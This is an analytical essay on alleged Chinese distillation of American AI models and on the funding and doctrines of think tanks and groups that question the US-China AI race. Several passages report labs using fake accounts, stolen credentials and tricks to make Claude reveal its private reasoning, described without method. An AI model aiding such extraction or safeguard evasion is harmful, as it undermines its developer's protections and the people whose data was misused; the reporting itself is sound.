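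This is a serious argument, and its second part doesn't depend on distillation being the main source of Chinese progress. The first part is weaker. A regular delay could also come from reading published research, hiring people who know what works, or learning that something is possible. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online. The puzzle about computing power is real but has several possible solutions.

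The timing also gives little support to the claim that distillation explains how Chinese models caught up. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a combined index of more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The three federal agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024". Much of the catching up therefore came before the campaigns, unless nearly all of it happened in the last few months of 2024 or the campaigns began earlier than the agencies could establish.

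SCSP's report is more cautious than its title might suggest. SCSP says that benchmark results can't distinguish China's own progress from gains made through distillation, and it calls the exchange counts allegations that nobody has independently verified. Its headline figure, at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies, combines Anthropic's February and June disclosures. The accounts of those exchanges in SCSP's report, Just Security and the news all rely on Anthropic's records, so they don't independently confirm one another.

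Mahmood goes much further, writing that Chinese developers cannot train state-of-the-art models independently and that it might be "hardly an exaggeration" to call them distillation outfits. Toner told the Senate a week later that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative and that a policy assuming otherwise would be mistaken. By Kaufmann's test for threat inflation, Mahmood's claim about ability looks inflated, but the claim that Chinese companies covertly distil American models on a huge scale does not.

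### Is it theft?

Sokhansanj thinks "theft" is the wrong word for distillation because it's hard to say what the distiller has stolen. The company that made the model still has it. Copyright doesn't cover the model's answers, since an AI can't be an author, and distillation doesn't copy the model's code or a patented method. Trade-secret law protects information that a company takes reasonable steps to hide, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers.

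Sokhansanj acknowledges that the last point would change if distillers could obtain information the company does hide, such as the model's full private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. By September, Anthropic was describing tricks that laboratories used to make Claude reveal its reasoning. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100, which means distillers had been getting some of it. Toner also told the Senate that distillation could perhaps count as acquiring trade secrets improperly if it let a company recreate a rival's training data. The legal case for calling some distillation theft is therefore stronger than it looked in the summer, though it would still have to hold up in court.

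Laws against unauthorized access to computers may fit better. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms of service generally hasn't been enough to violate the main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone who uses a false identity to get around a block is in a weaker legal position. Sokhansanj cites an appeals court decision upholding convictions under the act for entering other people's credentials on a state website to reach protected records. Using stolen API keys looks much more like that than like breaking terms of service.

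Export controls don't yet cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former official who ran the export control system, pointed out that asking a model questions over the internet isn't exporting it. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Wolf and describes a bill that would extend the controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud.

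Calling distillation theft could have legal consequences. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj worries that if lawmakers define distillation itself as theft, AI companies will eventually be able to use the definition against American competitors and makers of open-weight models, who also use distillation. A law against fraudulent accounts wouldn't carry that risk.

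The best-known reply to the allegations is still that the accusers built their own models on other people's work. When Anthropic made its accusations, Fortune noted that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk, who owns the rival AI company xAI, later admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's models.

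The Chinese government also accuses the Americans of a double standard. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. Six weeks earlier Beijing had accused the United States of distilling Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington* (2026). That accusation has little force if distillation is neutral. Beijing may only have meant that both sides do it, but neither statement answers the charge about false accounts and stolen cards.

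Sokhansanj makes a more careful version of the double-standard argument. AI companies learned from open-source software, published research and humanity's writing, and they improve their models with data from users. If they then win a broad right to stop anyone learning from their models, they will have drawn on common property and restricted what others can learn from the result. This argument opposes creating a new right, and it holds whether or not Chinese companies behaved badly.

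Just Security answers the charge of hypocrisy in three ways. The Chinese companies got past access restrictions with tens of thousands of false accounts. An American company that infringes copyright can be sued in American courts, while a Chinese laboratory is mostly beyond those courts' reach. And the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military, whatever the American companies did.

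The point about the courts is the strongest, because Anthropic was sued and paid. The point about false accounts is also good, but it shows only that the deception was wrong, not whether learning from a model's answers is wrong in itself. The hypocrisy charge weakens Anthropic's moral standing but has no bearing on whether distillation happened. It also doesn't address the harm to people whose credit cards and private conversations the resellers took, since those people had no part in training models on books.

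### What this leaves of the critics' case

The lawyers, executives and Chinese officials who make these replies don't speak for the Quincy Institute, AI Now or the peace groups. Much of the critics' best-known work on the AI race predates the February accusations, so it is of limited use here, but their usual methods still apply to the allegations.

The argument that the accusers have an interest in these allegations has plenty of support. Fudan University points out that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for American chip controls. The company said that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from distillation. It also said that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the discovery strengthens the case for controls. This may be true, but it is as hard to refute as the official reactions to R1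 were, unless Anthropic says how good a Chinese model made without distillation would have to be for the controls to count as a failure.

Anthropic also had money at stake. In June, its head of policy asked Congress for tighter controls on computing power while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba accusation was more likely to worry investors than to impress them. If a rival can cheaply copy what Anthropic sells, Anthropic's profits may not last. A company that only wanted to please investors might have kept quiet. Because the accusation could both help and hurt Anthropic financially, the company is less likely to have invented it.

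The critics would have a stronger case if they asked for an independent check of the records. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, study how much distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether it removes safeguards. The study would need access to the companies' logs. The companies would find it hard to object to a request for evidence, since they have asked for the government's help.

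Other parts of the critics' case don't depend on the answer. Even if Chinese companies distilled every American model, Facebook's use of China to resist a break-up would be no more convincing, and the defence contractors would still have their conflicts of interest. The allegations are a problem for critics who, like Food & Water Watch in July, treat the speed of Chinese progress as proof of what China can do alone. Anthropic was counting millions of exchanges between Chinese companies and Claude that same month, so some of that progress may have relied on American models.

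## Restraint think tanks and peace groups: funding, doctrine and record on China

Critics who question the funding behind warnings about China can expect questions about their own funding, which differs greatly from group to group. The Quincy Institute names its larger donors and refuses money from foreign governments. CODEPINK has received money from groups linked to an American businessman in Shanghai, whom a US grand jury was investigating in July 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Food & Water Watch make arguments similar to CODEPINK's about the AI race but have no known connection with him.

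### Soros, Koch and Quincy's other donors

Kinzer, in *In an astonishing turn, Soros and Charles Koch team up*, reported in the Boston Globe in 2019 that George Soros, who supports liberal causes, and Charles Koch, who supports libertarian ones, were funding a new foreign-policy think tank, the Quincy Institute. Their foundations each gave $500,000 and a handful of individuals added $800,000, so the two foundations supplied just over half of the launch money. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the institute, gives the same figures in its profile *Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft*, but takes them from the Globe. Quincy's later disclosures are better evidence, and they show that the two donors' giving has since diverged.

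| Donor | At the founding in 2019 | In 2024 | On the donor list of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch's network | $500,000 (Charles Koch Foundation) | $500,000 or more (Stand Together Trust) | $500,000 or more (Stand Together Trust) |
| Soros's Open Society Foundations | $500,000 | $100,000–249,999 | Not listed |

The 2024 figures come from the Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The newest figures come from a list covering the previous twelve months, published with Bacevich's *Letter from our Emeritus Chairman*. It is out of date to call Quincy a Soros-funded think tank, but Koch's network remains one of its largest donors. The Quincy Institute's *Financial Statements* (2025) put its 2024 income at $5.4 million, so $500,000 would be about 9 per cent. The real share may be higher, because the top donation category has no upper limit.

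The Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund each gave the Quincy Institute between $250,000 and $499,999 in 2024. Stephen Heintz, who runs the Rockefeller fund, also chairs Quincy's board. Three other board members, Francis Najafi, Michael Zak and Katrina vanden Heuvel, gave six-figure sums personally or through a foundation. Board members of American charities commonly help fund the organizations they oversee.

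Two entries on the Quincy Institute's donor list don't identify the person who gave the money. One of the largest gifts came from the "Lorien Fund at Fidelity Charitable", and another of at least $100,000 came from DonorsTrust. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity through which donors can recommend gifts anonymously. Quincy discloses more than the roughly 40 per cent of think tanks that name no donors, but when it updated its tracker of other think tanks' funding, it called transparency about money a minimum requirement for credibility.

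A few donors could gain from better relations with China. The foundation of East West Bank, a Californian bank that does much of its business between the United States and China, gave Quincy between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2024. That is less than 2 per cent of Quincy's income, so it can't explain much. Still, critics of a hawkish think tank would certainly mention a similar donation from a missile maker. No AI company appears on either list.

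Quincy's published rules bar the institute from taking money from foreign governments and its staff from accepting fees from them. Staff may accept help in kind to attend conferences if managers approve. Anyone the institute commissions to write must disclose funding from a government that might benefit from the recommendations. The rules published with Bacevich's letter do not ban money from arms makers, but Quincy took no money from them or the US government in 2024, according to its annual report.

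### Why restrainers start out sceptical

The Quincy Institute set out to question official warnings. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2022) describes its purpose as countering a "seemingly permanent consensus for war" in Washington and blames groupthink among foreign policy experts for the invasion of Iraq. Michael Swaine, who directed Quincy's East Asia programme after nearly twenty years at the Carnegie Endowment, has applied this scepticism to China most fully. His *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022) argues that American assessments of China's armed forces often rest on distorted evidence, sloppy logic and worst-case assumptions.

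The doctrine behind this begins with the security dilemma. A government can't be sure what another government's weapons are for, so measures that make one side feel safer make the other feel less safe. Suppose Washington decides that China's new ships are meant to dominate Asia, and responds by sending more forces to the region and restricting technology sales. Chinese leaders can't tell whether these measures are defensive. Some conclude that the United States wants to keep China down, and officials in Beijing who had argued for moderation lose influence. China builds more ships, which Americans then cite as proof that they were right. Swaine calls this a vicious cycle and thinks it could cause a war that neither side needed to fight.

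If rivals behave that way, an exaggerated warning does harm even when everyone who repeats it is sincere. Swaine concludes that overestimating China can be at least as dangerous as underestimating it, and this conclusion is why restrainers are sceptical of such warnings before they have seen the details.

Acting on a warning makes sense if the expected harm from ignoring it is greater than the expected harm from responding to a false alarm. If missing a real threat would do three times as much harm as responding to an imaginary one, acting makes sense when the threat is judged more than 25 per cent likely. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. A hawk and a restrainer could therefore agree that a danger is 40 per cent likely and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about how harmful each mistake would be.

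But the harm done by false alarms is a reason to be slow to act, not a reason to think that a particular alarm is false. To argue that it is false, a restrainer needs evidence that warnings of that kind are usually exaggerated. The missile gap supports that claim, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 counts against it. Restrainers can easily slip from thinking that acting on a warning would be dangerous to thinking that the warning probably isn't true. Hawks can just as easily conclude that a warning is probably true because ignoring it would be dangerous.

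These arguments don't assume that China is harmless. Swaine writes that Beijing is trying to weaken American influence in some areas, and that it sometimes breaks laws and international norms. The Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes China as a technological and economic superpower with a rapidly expanding military. Swaine doesn't want the United States to leave Asia, and recommends what he calls active denial, meaning forces that could stop China from controlling the seas around it but would be unlikely to escalate a crisis quickly.

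Swaine has applied the doctrine most fully to Taiwan. Swaine (2022), in *Ending the Destructive Sino-U.S. Interaction Over Taiwan*, treated Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island that year and the unusually aggressive Chinese exercises that followed as part of the cycle, and proposed that the two governments reassure each other. In a later brief, Swaine (2025) called Taiwan an important American interest but not a vital one, by which he meant that it wouldn't justify going to war. He thought China unlikely to respond to a milder American policy by attacking, because Beijing would become more confident of getting its way peacefully and because an invasion would still be very risky. Some of that risk comes from the military pressure that restrainers want to reduce.

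The trade war of 2025 is a better test because both sides acted publicly. In Responsible Statecraft's *Trump and Xi meet on a 'rotting' diplomatic foundation* (2026), Jake Werner, Swaine's successor, recounts how China retaliated against Trump's new tariffs, Trump raised them to 145 per cent, and China cut off supplies of rare earths, metals that American industry and the US military need. Trump soon returned to negotiations. Five months later the Commerce Department greatly expanded its blacklist of Chinese companies. China imposed much wider controls on rare earths in response, and Trump backed down again.

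The episode supports the restrainers' view of how China reacts to pressure, but it doesn't show that pressure always makes a rival more hostile. The United States gave way, as hawks expect a rival to do when the pressure is strong enough. The response may depend on which side has more leverage, and China had more in 2025. Werner calls the outcome a "balance of economic terror", and it has at least kept the trade war from getting worse.

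### When Russia invaded Ukraine

The doctrine's hardest test so far was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American officials had warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade. They were correct, but anyone who routinely discounted alarming American claims about rivals would have discounted these warnings too. Many restrainers had argued for years that expanding NATO would provoke Russia, so they already had an explanation when the invasion came.

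Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear weapons expert, gave up his Quincy fellowship over Ukraine in July 2022. Paul Eaton, a retired army general, also left over the issue. Cirincione told the magazine Mother Jones that the institute excused Russian actions because it thought American policy had provoked them. Trita Parsi, Quincy's executive vice-president, said this misrepresented the institute's position.

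The resignations show that people who shared Quincy's dislike of American wars could disagree about who was responsible for this one. They don't show who was right, but they point to a weakness in the doctrine. If restrainers take a quiet rival to show that there was no threat, and an invasion to show that the United States provoked it, nothing a rival does can count against the doctrine. Officials who treated both weak and strong Chinese models as arguments for chip controls made the same mistake. Restrainers could avoid it by agreeing to count it as evidence against their view if a rival pushes harder after the pressure on it has eased.

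Quincy kept to its position, and by 2025 its Eurasia team was seeking compromises that would satisfy the core interests of all sides in Ukraine and helping the White House interpret Russian diplomatic signals. The dispute doesn't seem to have deterred the Carnegie Corporation, the main foundation funding that work, which renewed its support for the Eurasia programme for two years in June 2023.

### What Werner proposes for trade, research and AI

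Werner, a historian of modern China, directs Quincy's East Asia programme. He helped found Justice Is Global, a campaign to reform the world economy, and Critical China Scholars, a network of academics.

Werner's main proposal, in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship* (2026), is that the United States invite Chinese companies to build factories for products such as batteries and electric cars. The companies would have to share technology, meet labour standards and accept security safeguards. Werner points out that a proposed European law would set similar conditions, and that China used the same techniques on foreign investors during its own rise. American hawks usually describe China's forced technology transfer as an offence close to theft, but Werner treats it as a sensible policy that Americans should copy.

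The paper itself warns that the United States risks falling behind in batteries and robotics, with serious consequences for national security, and might become an "economic backwater". Some of the evidence comes from Jim Farley, the head of Ford, who called his experience of Chinese cars humbling. Farley also wants to work with Chinese carmakers, so his interest in this warning is much like a defence contractor's interest in warnings about the Chinese military.

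AI isn't part of that plan. Werner's most direct comments on it appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, while he was visiting Beijing in the spring of 2025. *Why US, China must cooperate on AI governance* (Dang, 2025) reports him saying that it was very important for the two countries to work together on AI's potential problems. He also called for a global framework to reduce the threats to humanity and employment, and said that people in China have a right to pursue growth through better technology. The newspaper paraphrased most of this and could choose what to include, so the article is a poor guide to how much he would criticize China on AI. It does show that his concerns about AI go beyond the arms race. But it doesn't describe the rules, inspections or ways of dealing with cheating that a framework would need.

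Quincy's writers have come closer to the subject of theft in their work on scientific research. In *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, Simon and Wagner (2025) argued that both countries had turned from open science to "scientific nationalism". In a follow-up, *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) proposed a shared system for classifying research by sensitivity, so that scientists could police themselves and universities wouldn't have to suspect every joint project with China. This seems reasonable after the failures of the China Initiative, but it would do nothing about distillation, because a company that opens thousands of false accounts isn't taking part in a research collaboration.

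The restraint doctrine could still help explain distillation. Chip controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power, which makes training on the answers of another company's model more attractive. On this view, some of the copying is a response to American pressure and might decline if that pressure eased.

The events of 2026 give that idea little support. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to seek "constructive strategic stability", yet Anthropic reported far more distillation by Alibaba and Moonshot between May and July than it had for either company before. The evidence is imperfect, since the chip controls stayed in place and Anthropic may have got better at spotting the traffic. But the increase fits the simpler explanation that companies distil American models because it is cheap and useful, regardless of diplomacy between Washington and Beijing.

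Werner wrote in September that Trump doesn't try to block China's technological development, but two months earlier the administration had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Werner's article is mainly about trade and diplomacy, where the description is more accurate. A restrainer who looked only at those subjects could easily miss that relations over technology were getting worse.

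### Money or conviction

Quincy's views conflict with its donors' wishes in several cases, which suggests that money doesn't explain them. Kinzer describes the Kochs as dreaming of cutting taxes and dismantling government, yet Responsible Statecraft ran an article calling for AI regulation in 2024, when the Koch network was among Quincy's largest donors. Werner's investment plan includes an active industrial policy and protections for trade unions, which libertarians generally dislike. The donors also want quite different things, so Quincy could hardly please all of them on any subject except war.

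Soros's Open Society provided more than a quarter of Quincy's launch money but at most 5 per cent of its income in 2024, and then disappeared from the donor list. This comes close to a natural experiment on whether the funding shaped Quincy's position on China, which is still recognizably the same. The same test isn't possible for the Koch money, which hasn't stopped.

People at Quincy also held these views before it could pay them. In July 2019, while still at the Carnegie Endowment, Swaine co-wrote an open letter with four others in the Washington Post headed "China is not an enemy". Werner has argued for coexistence with China since 2022, under both Biden and Trump, as the titles listed on The Nation's regularly updated author page, *Jake Werner* (2019), show. Foundations can find such people and give them a bigger audience. In 2025 the Ford Foundation gave Quincy $550,000 to expand its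 work on a foreign policy centred on "diplomacy and military restraint", which the institute already wanted. The same process probably explains much of the hawkish think tanks' funding.

Other restraint think tanks offer limited help in separating the influence of money from that of belief. The Cato Institute is libertarian, and Defense Priorities is a smaller organization that works only on foreign policy. Both want fewer American military commitments, and neither shares Quincy's progressive side. But Charles Koch helped found Cato in the 1970s, and his network has also supported Defense Priorities. If all three agree about China, that could be because the argument persuades people with different politics or because the same donor likes it.

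The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank outside the restraint movement, accepts money from defence contractors. Its paper *AI and Grand Strategy* nonetheless argues that AI rewards restraint, which would be hard to explain if contractors' money decided what CSIS published. One paper doesn't show what CSIS usually publishes, but it does show that the argument for restraint can appear without funding from restrainers.

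Conviction therefore explains Quincy's position better than money does, but sincere people can be as biased as paid ones. *A Program for Progressive China Policy* (Werner 2024) includes a note that it is written for progressives and that Quincy is trying to build a similar case for conservatives. An organization that looks for two sets of reasons for the same conclusion has already reached it. Advocacy groups of every kind work this way, including those that want a harder line on China, so their publications are likely to present the evidence for their own side more fully.

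Werner doesn't think money explains everything his opponents say, either. He has accused Republicans of giving cover to Pentagon profiteering, as Quincy's studies of contractors do at greater length. In his 2026 paper, he attributes much of the hawkishness to a loss of confidence in the American economy, and some to the hope that a foreign enemy will unite a divided country. These explanations are kinder than the charge of profiteering but harder to test.

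### CODEPINK and Neville Roy Singham

The questions about CODEPINK are more serious. In August 2023 a New York Times investigation reported that Neville Roy Singham, an American who made a fortune in software and lives in Shanghai, worked closely with the Chinese government's media operation and paid for pro-China messages around the world through a network of charities and companies. Singham is married to Jodie Evans, a co-founder of CODEPINK. According to the Times, about a quarter of the group's donations since 2017, more than $1.4 million, came from two organizations linked to him.

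The newspaper also reported that Evans had criticized China's treatment of women's rights activists in 2015 and had since become a defender of its government. Her change of view followed a change in funding, which was not the case at Quincy. It also followed a change in her private life, and people do adopt the opinions of those they live with. Evans told the Times that she didn't follow the direction of any political party or government, and Singham also denied doing so.

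Congress has since concentrated on recipients of Singham's money other than CODEPINK. In May the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cited the Times investigation in letters to three of them: The People's Forum, an activist centre in New York; BreakThrough News, a news outlet; and Tricontinental, a research institute. It subpoenaed all three in July (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits*, 2026).

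The sums reported for The People's Forum are much larger than any reported for CODEPINK. In a letter accompanying the subpoenas, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) said that more than $22 million went from Singham's donor-advised fund to The People's Forum between 2017 and 2022, and that Goldman Sachs closed the fund in early 2024. The figure comes from a Fox News report by Asra Nomani, who then helped cover the subpoenas for Fox, so the committee's letter and the network's coverage shouldn't count as separate sources for it. The People's Forum has defended its decision to take Singham's money.

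A grand jury in New York was also investigating Singham, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*. The inquiry began with possible violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of foreign governments to register. The House Ways and Means Committee welcomed the investigation in *Trump Administration Investigation into Shanghai Singham Network Aligns with Committee Oversight* (2026). An investigation isn't a charge. Taking a gift from someone who admires the Chinese government isn't a crime either, since the law covers people who act at the direction or request of a foreign government.

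The targets say the inquiries are political. Sundaram (2026), in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*, quotes the group's director, Manolo De Los Santos, calling the subpoena an attack on free speech. The claim has some support, since the committee chairman's letters had also cited the group's opposition to the war against Iran and to other Trump administration policies. Whether the inquiries are political doesn't determine whether the group follows China's wishes. Common Dreams reported that press freedom groups consider the subpoena of BreakThrough News a dangerous step.

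CODEPINK joined the protest. In *'McCarthy trials'*, Dorgan and Nomani (2026) describe its co-founder Medea Benjamin rallying behind BreakThrough News, and critics calling the inquiry a McCarthyist witch hunt, a reference to Joseph McCarthy, the senator who accused many Americans of communist sympathies in the 1950s. The comparison is fair as a warning about how such inquiries can go wrong, but it doesn't answer the question about money. McCarthy often had no evidence that the people he accused had any connection with a foreign power, whereas Singham's gifts are on record and the dispute is about what they bought.

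CODEPINK's word on China therefore deserves as little weight as Palantir's, since a group with this history would probably defend China regardless of the evidence. But anyone can check Megan Russell's claim about China's navy without knowing who funds CODEPINK.

### The same argument without the money

People with no known link to Singham make similar arguments about the AI race, so his money can't be the only reason for them. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks talk of a race has made cooperation with China unacceptable to many people in American government and industry. He believes Chinese leaders worry more than American politicians about AI's effects on society and might be willing to share what they have learned about governing it. Kulacki heard much of this from a Chinese expert who may not have felt free to criticize Beijing.

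Kulacki's main argument against American pressure is historical. He writes that Washington has repeatedly restricted China's access to technology since the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, and that China has advanced anyway. Some analysts think the restrictions even helped by forcing China to become self-reliant. Kulacki grants that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions, but he still concludes that they failed to slow it down. He would need to know how fast China would otherwise have advanced to support that conclusion. Moonshot's reported fear of losing its overseas computing power suggests that at least some restrictions do slow Chinese companies.

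Kulacki also expects this kind of economic rivalry to end in armed conflict unless international rules limit it, as the trade agreements made after the Second World War were supposed to do. This is the same cycle that restrainers describe, applied to trade instead of warships. But in the postwar period he admires, the two main Cold War rivals traded very little with each other and didn't fight. That doesn't refute him, but it suggests that avoiding war depends on more than trade rules.

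Food & Water Watch reaches a similar conclusion, but starts from its opposition to building very large data centres, which use a lot of water and electricity. The biggest proposals would need as much power as 3.75 million American households. Developers often say that the United States needs these data centres to beat China. Food & Water Watch answers that only companies pursuing AGI need them, and that the robots and smart products China wants take far less computing power. It expects both countries' approaches to leave citizens with less control over their lives, and doesn't claim that China's is better.

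The group stands to gain from this argument, because a race with China is one of its opponents' best reasons for building data centres. The group's evidence is also thin. The Chinese companies that make chatbots and programming tools are so short of computing power that many have rented it abroad. If China needs fewer data centres, that may be partly because it can't buy enough chips to fill them.

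Some of the group's opponents have tried to discredit it by alleging that it takes Chinese money. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, said that China was funding the movement against data centres. Food & Water Watch denies this and says that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claim. It also argues that O'Leary has no evidence because evidence of a falsehood can't exist, but this assumes that his claim is false. The argument was unnecessary, since the burden of proof was on O'Leary. People also have local reasons to oppose a data centre, such as noise, water use and electricity bills. By July, campaigners had helped to defeat more than $130 billion worth of projects that year.

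By autumn the argument had spread well beyond the groups that started it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an October opinion article, accuses the government and technology companies of using fear of China to win over Americans who dislike the AI boom. Readers may find that persuasive because of what they know about data centres, even if they have no view of China. O'Leary's claim about foreign money does not account for this possibility, and neither would using the Singham investigation against everyone who doubts the race.

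## The AI Now Institute: origins, funding and view of AI

The AI Now Institute doubts warnings about China mostly because of what it believes about technology companies and AI, whereas restrainers doubt them because of what they believe about rival states. The institute's researchers think that a handful of American companies have too much power, and that AI works much less well than those companies say. Together, these views give them little reason to worry about a stolen model.

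### From Google and Microsoft to the Federal Trade Commission

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the institute at New York University in November 2017. Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google, both companies the institute would later criticize. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, the institute's original subjects included healthcare, law, civil rights, biased data and automation at work, but not China or war.

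At the launch, Crawford spoke of AI's "extraordinary potential upsides", including help with climate change, but also warned that the arrival of such tools was "deeply connected to power". The institute still gives that warning but is now much less optimistic about AI. In its 2025 report, Brennan and colleagues call the belief that AI will help solve the climate crisis "insidious".

Military work became a concern in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video. Whittaker helped organize the protest and left Google the following year. AI Now's 2019 report came from people involved in that protest, and it named the defence establishment among the loudest promoters of an AI arms race.

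The institute's present leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, have worked in government. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, appointed them and Whittaker to an informal group on AI strategy. According to the AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak* page, Kak finished her time at the FTC in 2022 as senior adviser on AI.

*AI Now Institute*, a profile on the conservative website InfluenceWatch, repeats the Daily Wire's complaint that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, one of AI Now's funders, used groups he supported to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The profile gets the institute's founding year wrong by a decade, but its information about the appointments comes from the FTC's own announcement.

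In its studies, Quincy treats similar moves between the Pentagon and its contractors as a conflict of interest. AI Now had no contract to win from the FTC, but the appointments gave it a way to advance its cause, through influence over an agency that regulates the companies it criticizes. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, already favoured tougher antitrust enforcement and probably chose people who agreed with her, much as defence companies hire people who are already hawks.

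AI Now also campaigns. In October 2026 it co-hosted a "People's AI Assembly" in New York, where the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centres. Kak had served on Mamdani's transition team. AI Now's publications, like Quincy's, are therefore the work of researchers who also want a particular political result.

### Who pays for the research

The AI Now Institute says it has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. It was previously funded by Microsoft Research and Google's DeepMind, among others, according to an InfluenceWatch profile that took its list from AI Now's website in June 2024. Its funders at that date were Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate, which Omidyar also founded.

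AI Now's website names its current funders without saying how much each gives, but some of them publish the amounts.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | $1.5 million | 2017 | Not stated |
| Ford Foundation | $367,500 | November 2025 | Research on concentrated power in the technology industry |
| MacArthur Foundation | $2 million | February 2026 | Work on national security and AI |
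| Humanity AI, a fund set up by ten foundations | $500,000 | 2026 | Policy research on labour, climate and government |

The Luminate figure comes from the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* entry, which lists the grant twice, so the true figure could be $3 million. The two most recent grants appear in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

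Outsiders cannot yet tell what share of AI Now's income comes from these grants. A non-profit called Aspiration used to handle its money, and AI Now's website still described that arrangement in late 2025, although the institute had gained tax-exempt status in its own name that June. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc* profile shows no annual financial return so far. AI Now is less transparent than Quincy, which publishes its accounts and the size range of each large gift.

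AI Now says its funding is in general "not earmarked to specific projects". The MacArthur grant, which is larger than the other two recent grants combined, is for work on national security and AI, the field in which AI Now disputes official warnings. This doesn't necessarily contradict AI Now's statement, since a field is broader than a project and "in general" allows exceptions. AI Now's list of staff, fellows and advisers grew from 14 names to 21 in about a year, and the additions include a senior fellow in economic and national security and an adviser on geopolitics.

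The funders clearly sympathize with AI Now's conclusions. Ford titled its grant *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power* and named the technology industry as the culprit. MacArthur said that Humanity AI would help people understand that Silicon Valley's vision for AI "is not inevitable". But AI Now had built its 2025 report around that idea at least eight months before the MacArthur grant, and it had been attacking talk of an arms race since 2019. Foundations seem to have found researchers who already agreed with them, as they did at Quincy.

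The Ford Foundation funds both AI Now and Quincy, and Open Society has given to both. Their agreement that fear of China serves American companies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no funders in common. Still, AI Now has no known Chinese funders and says it no longer takes money from companies that sell AI, so the most obvious suspicions about the critics' funding don't apply to it today.

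### Why AI Now calls AGI a myth

Brennan and colleagues think the public debate about AI should focus less on whether ChatGPT is useful than on whether the unaccountable power of its maker, OpenAI, is good for society. In their account, researchers found around 2012 that they could greatly improve AI by giving existing methods more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already controlled most of both, so they had a strong incentive to treat "bigger is better" as a law of nature. Smaller companies then had to rent computing power from these large companies and rely on them to reach customers.

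If the main danger is the power of large AI companies, even an accurate warning about China can do harm, because governments respond by giving those companies subsidies, land and electricity. Theft plays little part in this argument. Nothing suggests that AI Now welcomes theft from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it already considers both companies too powerful.

A chapter called "The AGI Mythology" adds the second belief, that the promise of AGI protects this power. The chapter argues that nobody has defined AGI well enough to say when it has arrived. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of "geniuses in a data center", while an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profits. AGI can therefore always seem close without ever arriving. Meanwhile, investors keep paying for larger data centres, and governments put off dealing with the AI people already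 use.

Anyone who objects to a present harm may also be told that AGI will more than make up for it. The chapter cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate because people weren't organized to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, building more data centres is the best hope for the climate, and nobody has to explain how AGI would solve the problem. Nurses, teachers and others who know their field well lose influence to AI experts.

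Part of the paper's evidence is a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was useful evidence in early 2025 against company leaders who said AGI was two years away. But the question covered only one route to AGI, and models have improved a great deal since.

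The survey also provides little information about China. An AI system could help an army plan attacks or find weaknesses in an enemy's computers long before it could do nearly all mental work. AI Now's chapter offers evidence that AGI isn't close, but none that it doesn't matter much if China catches up.

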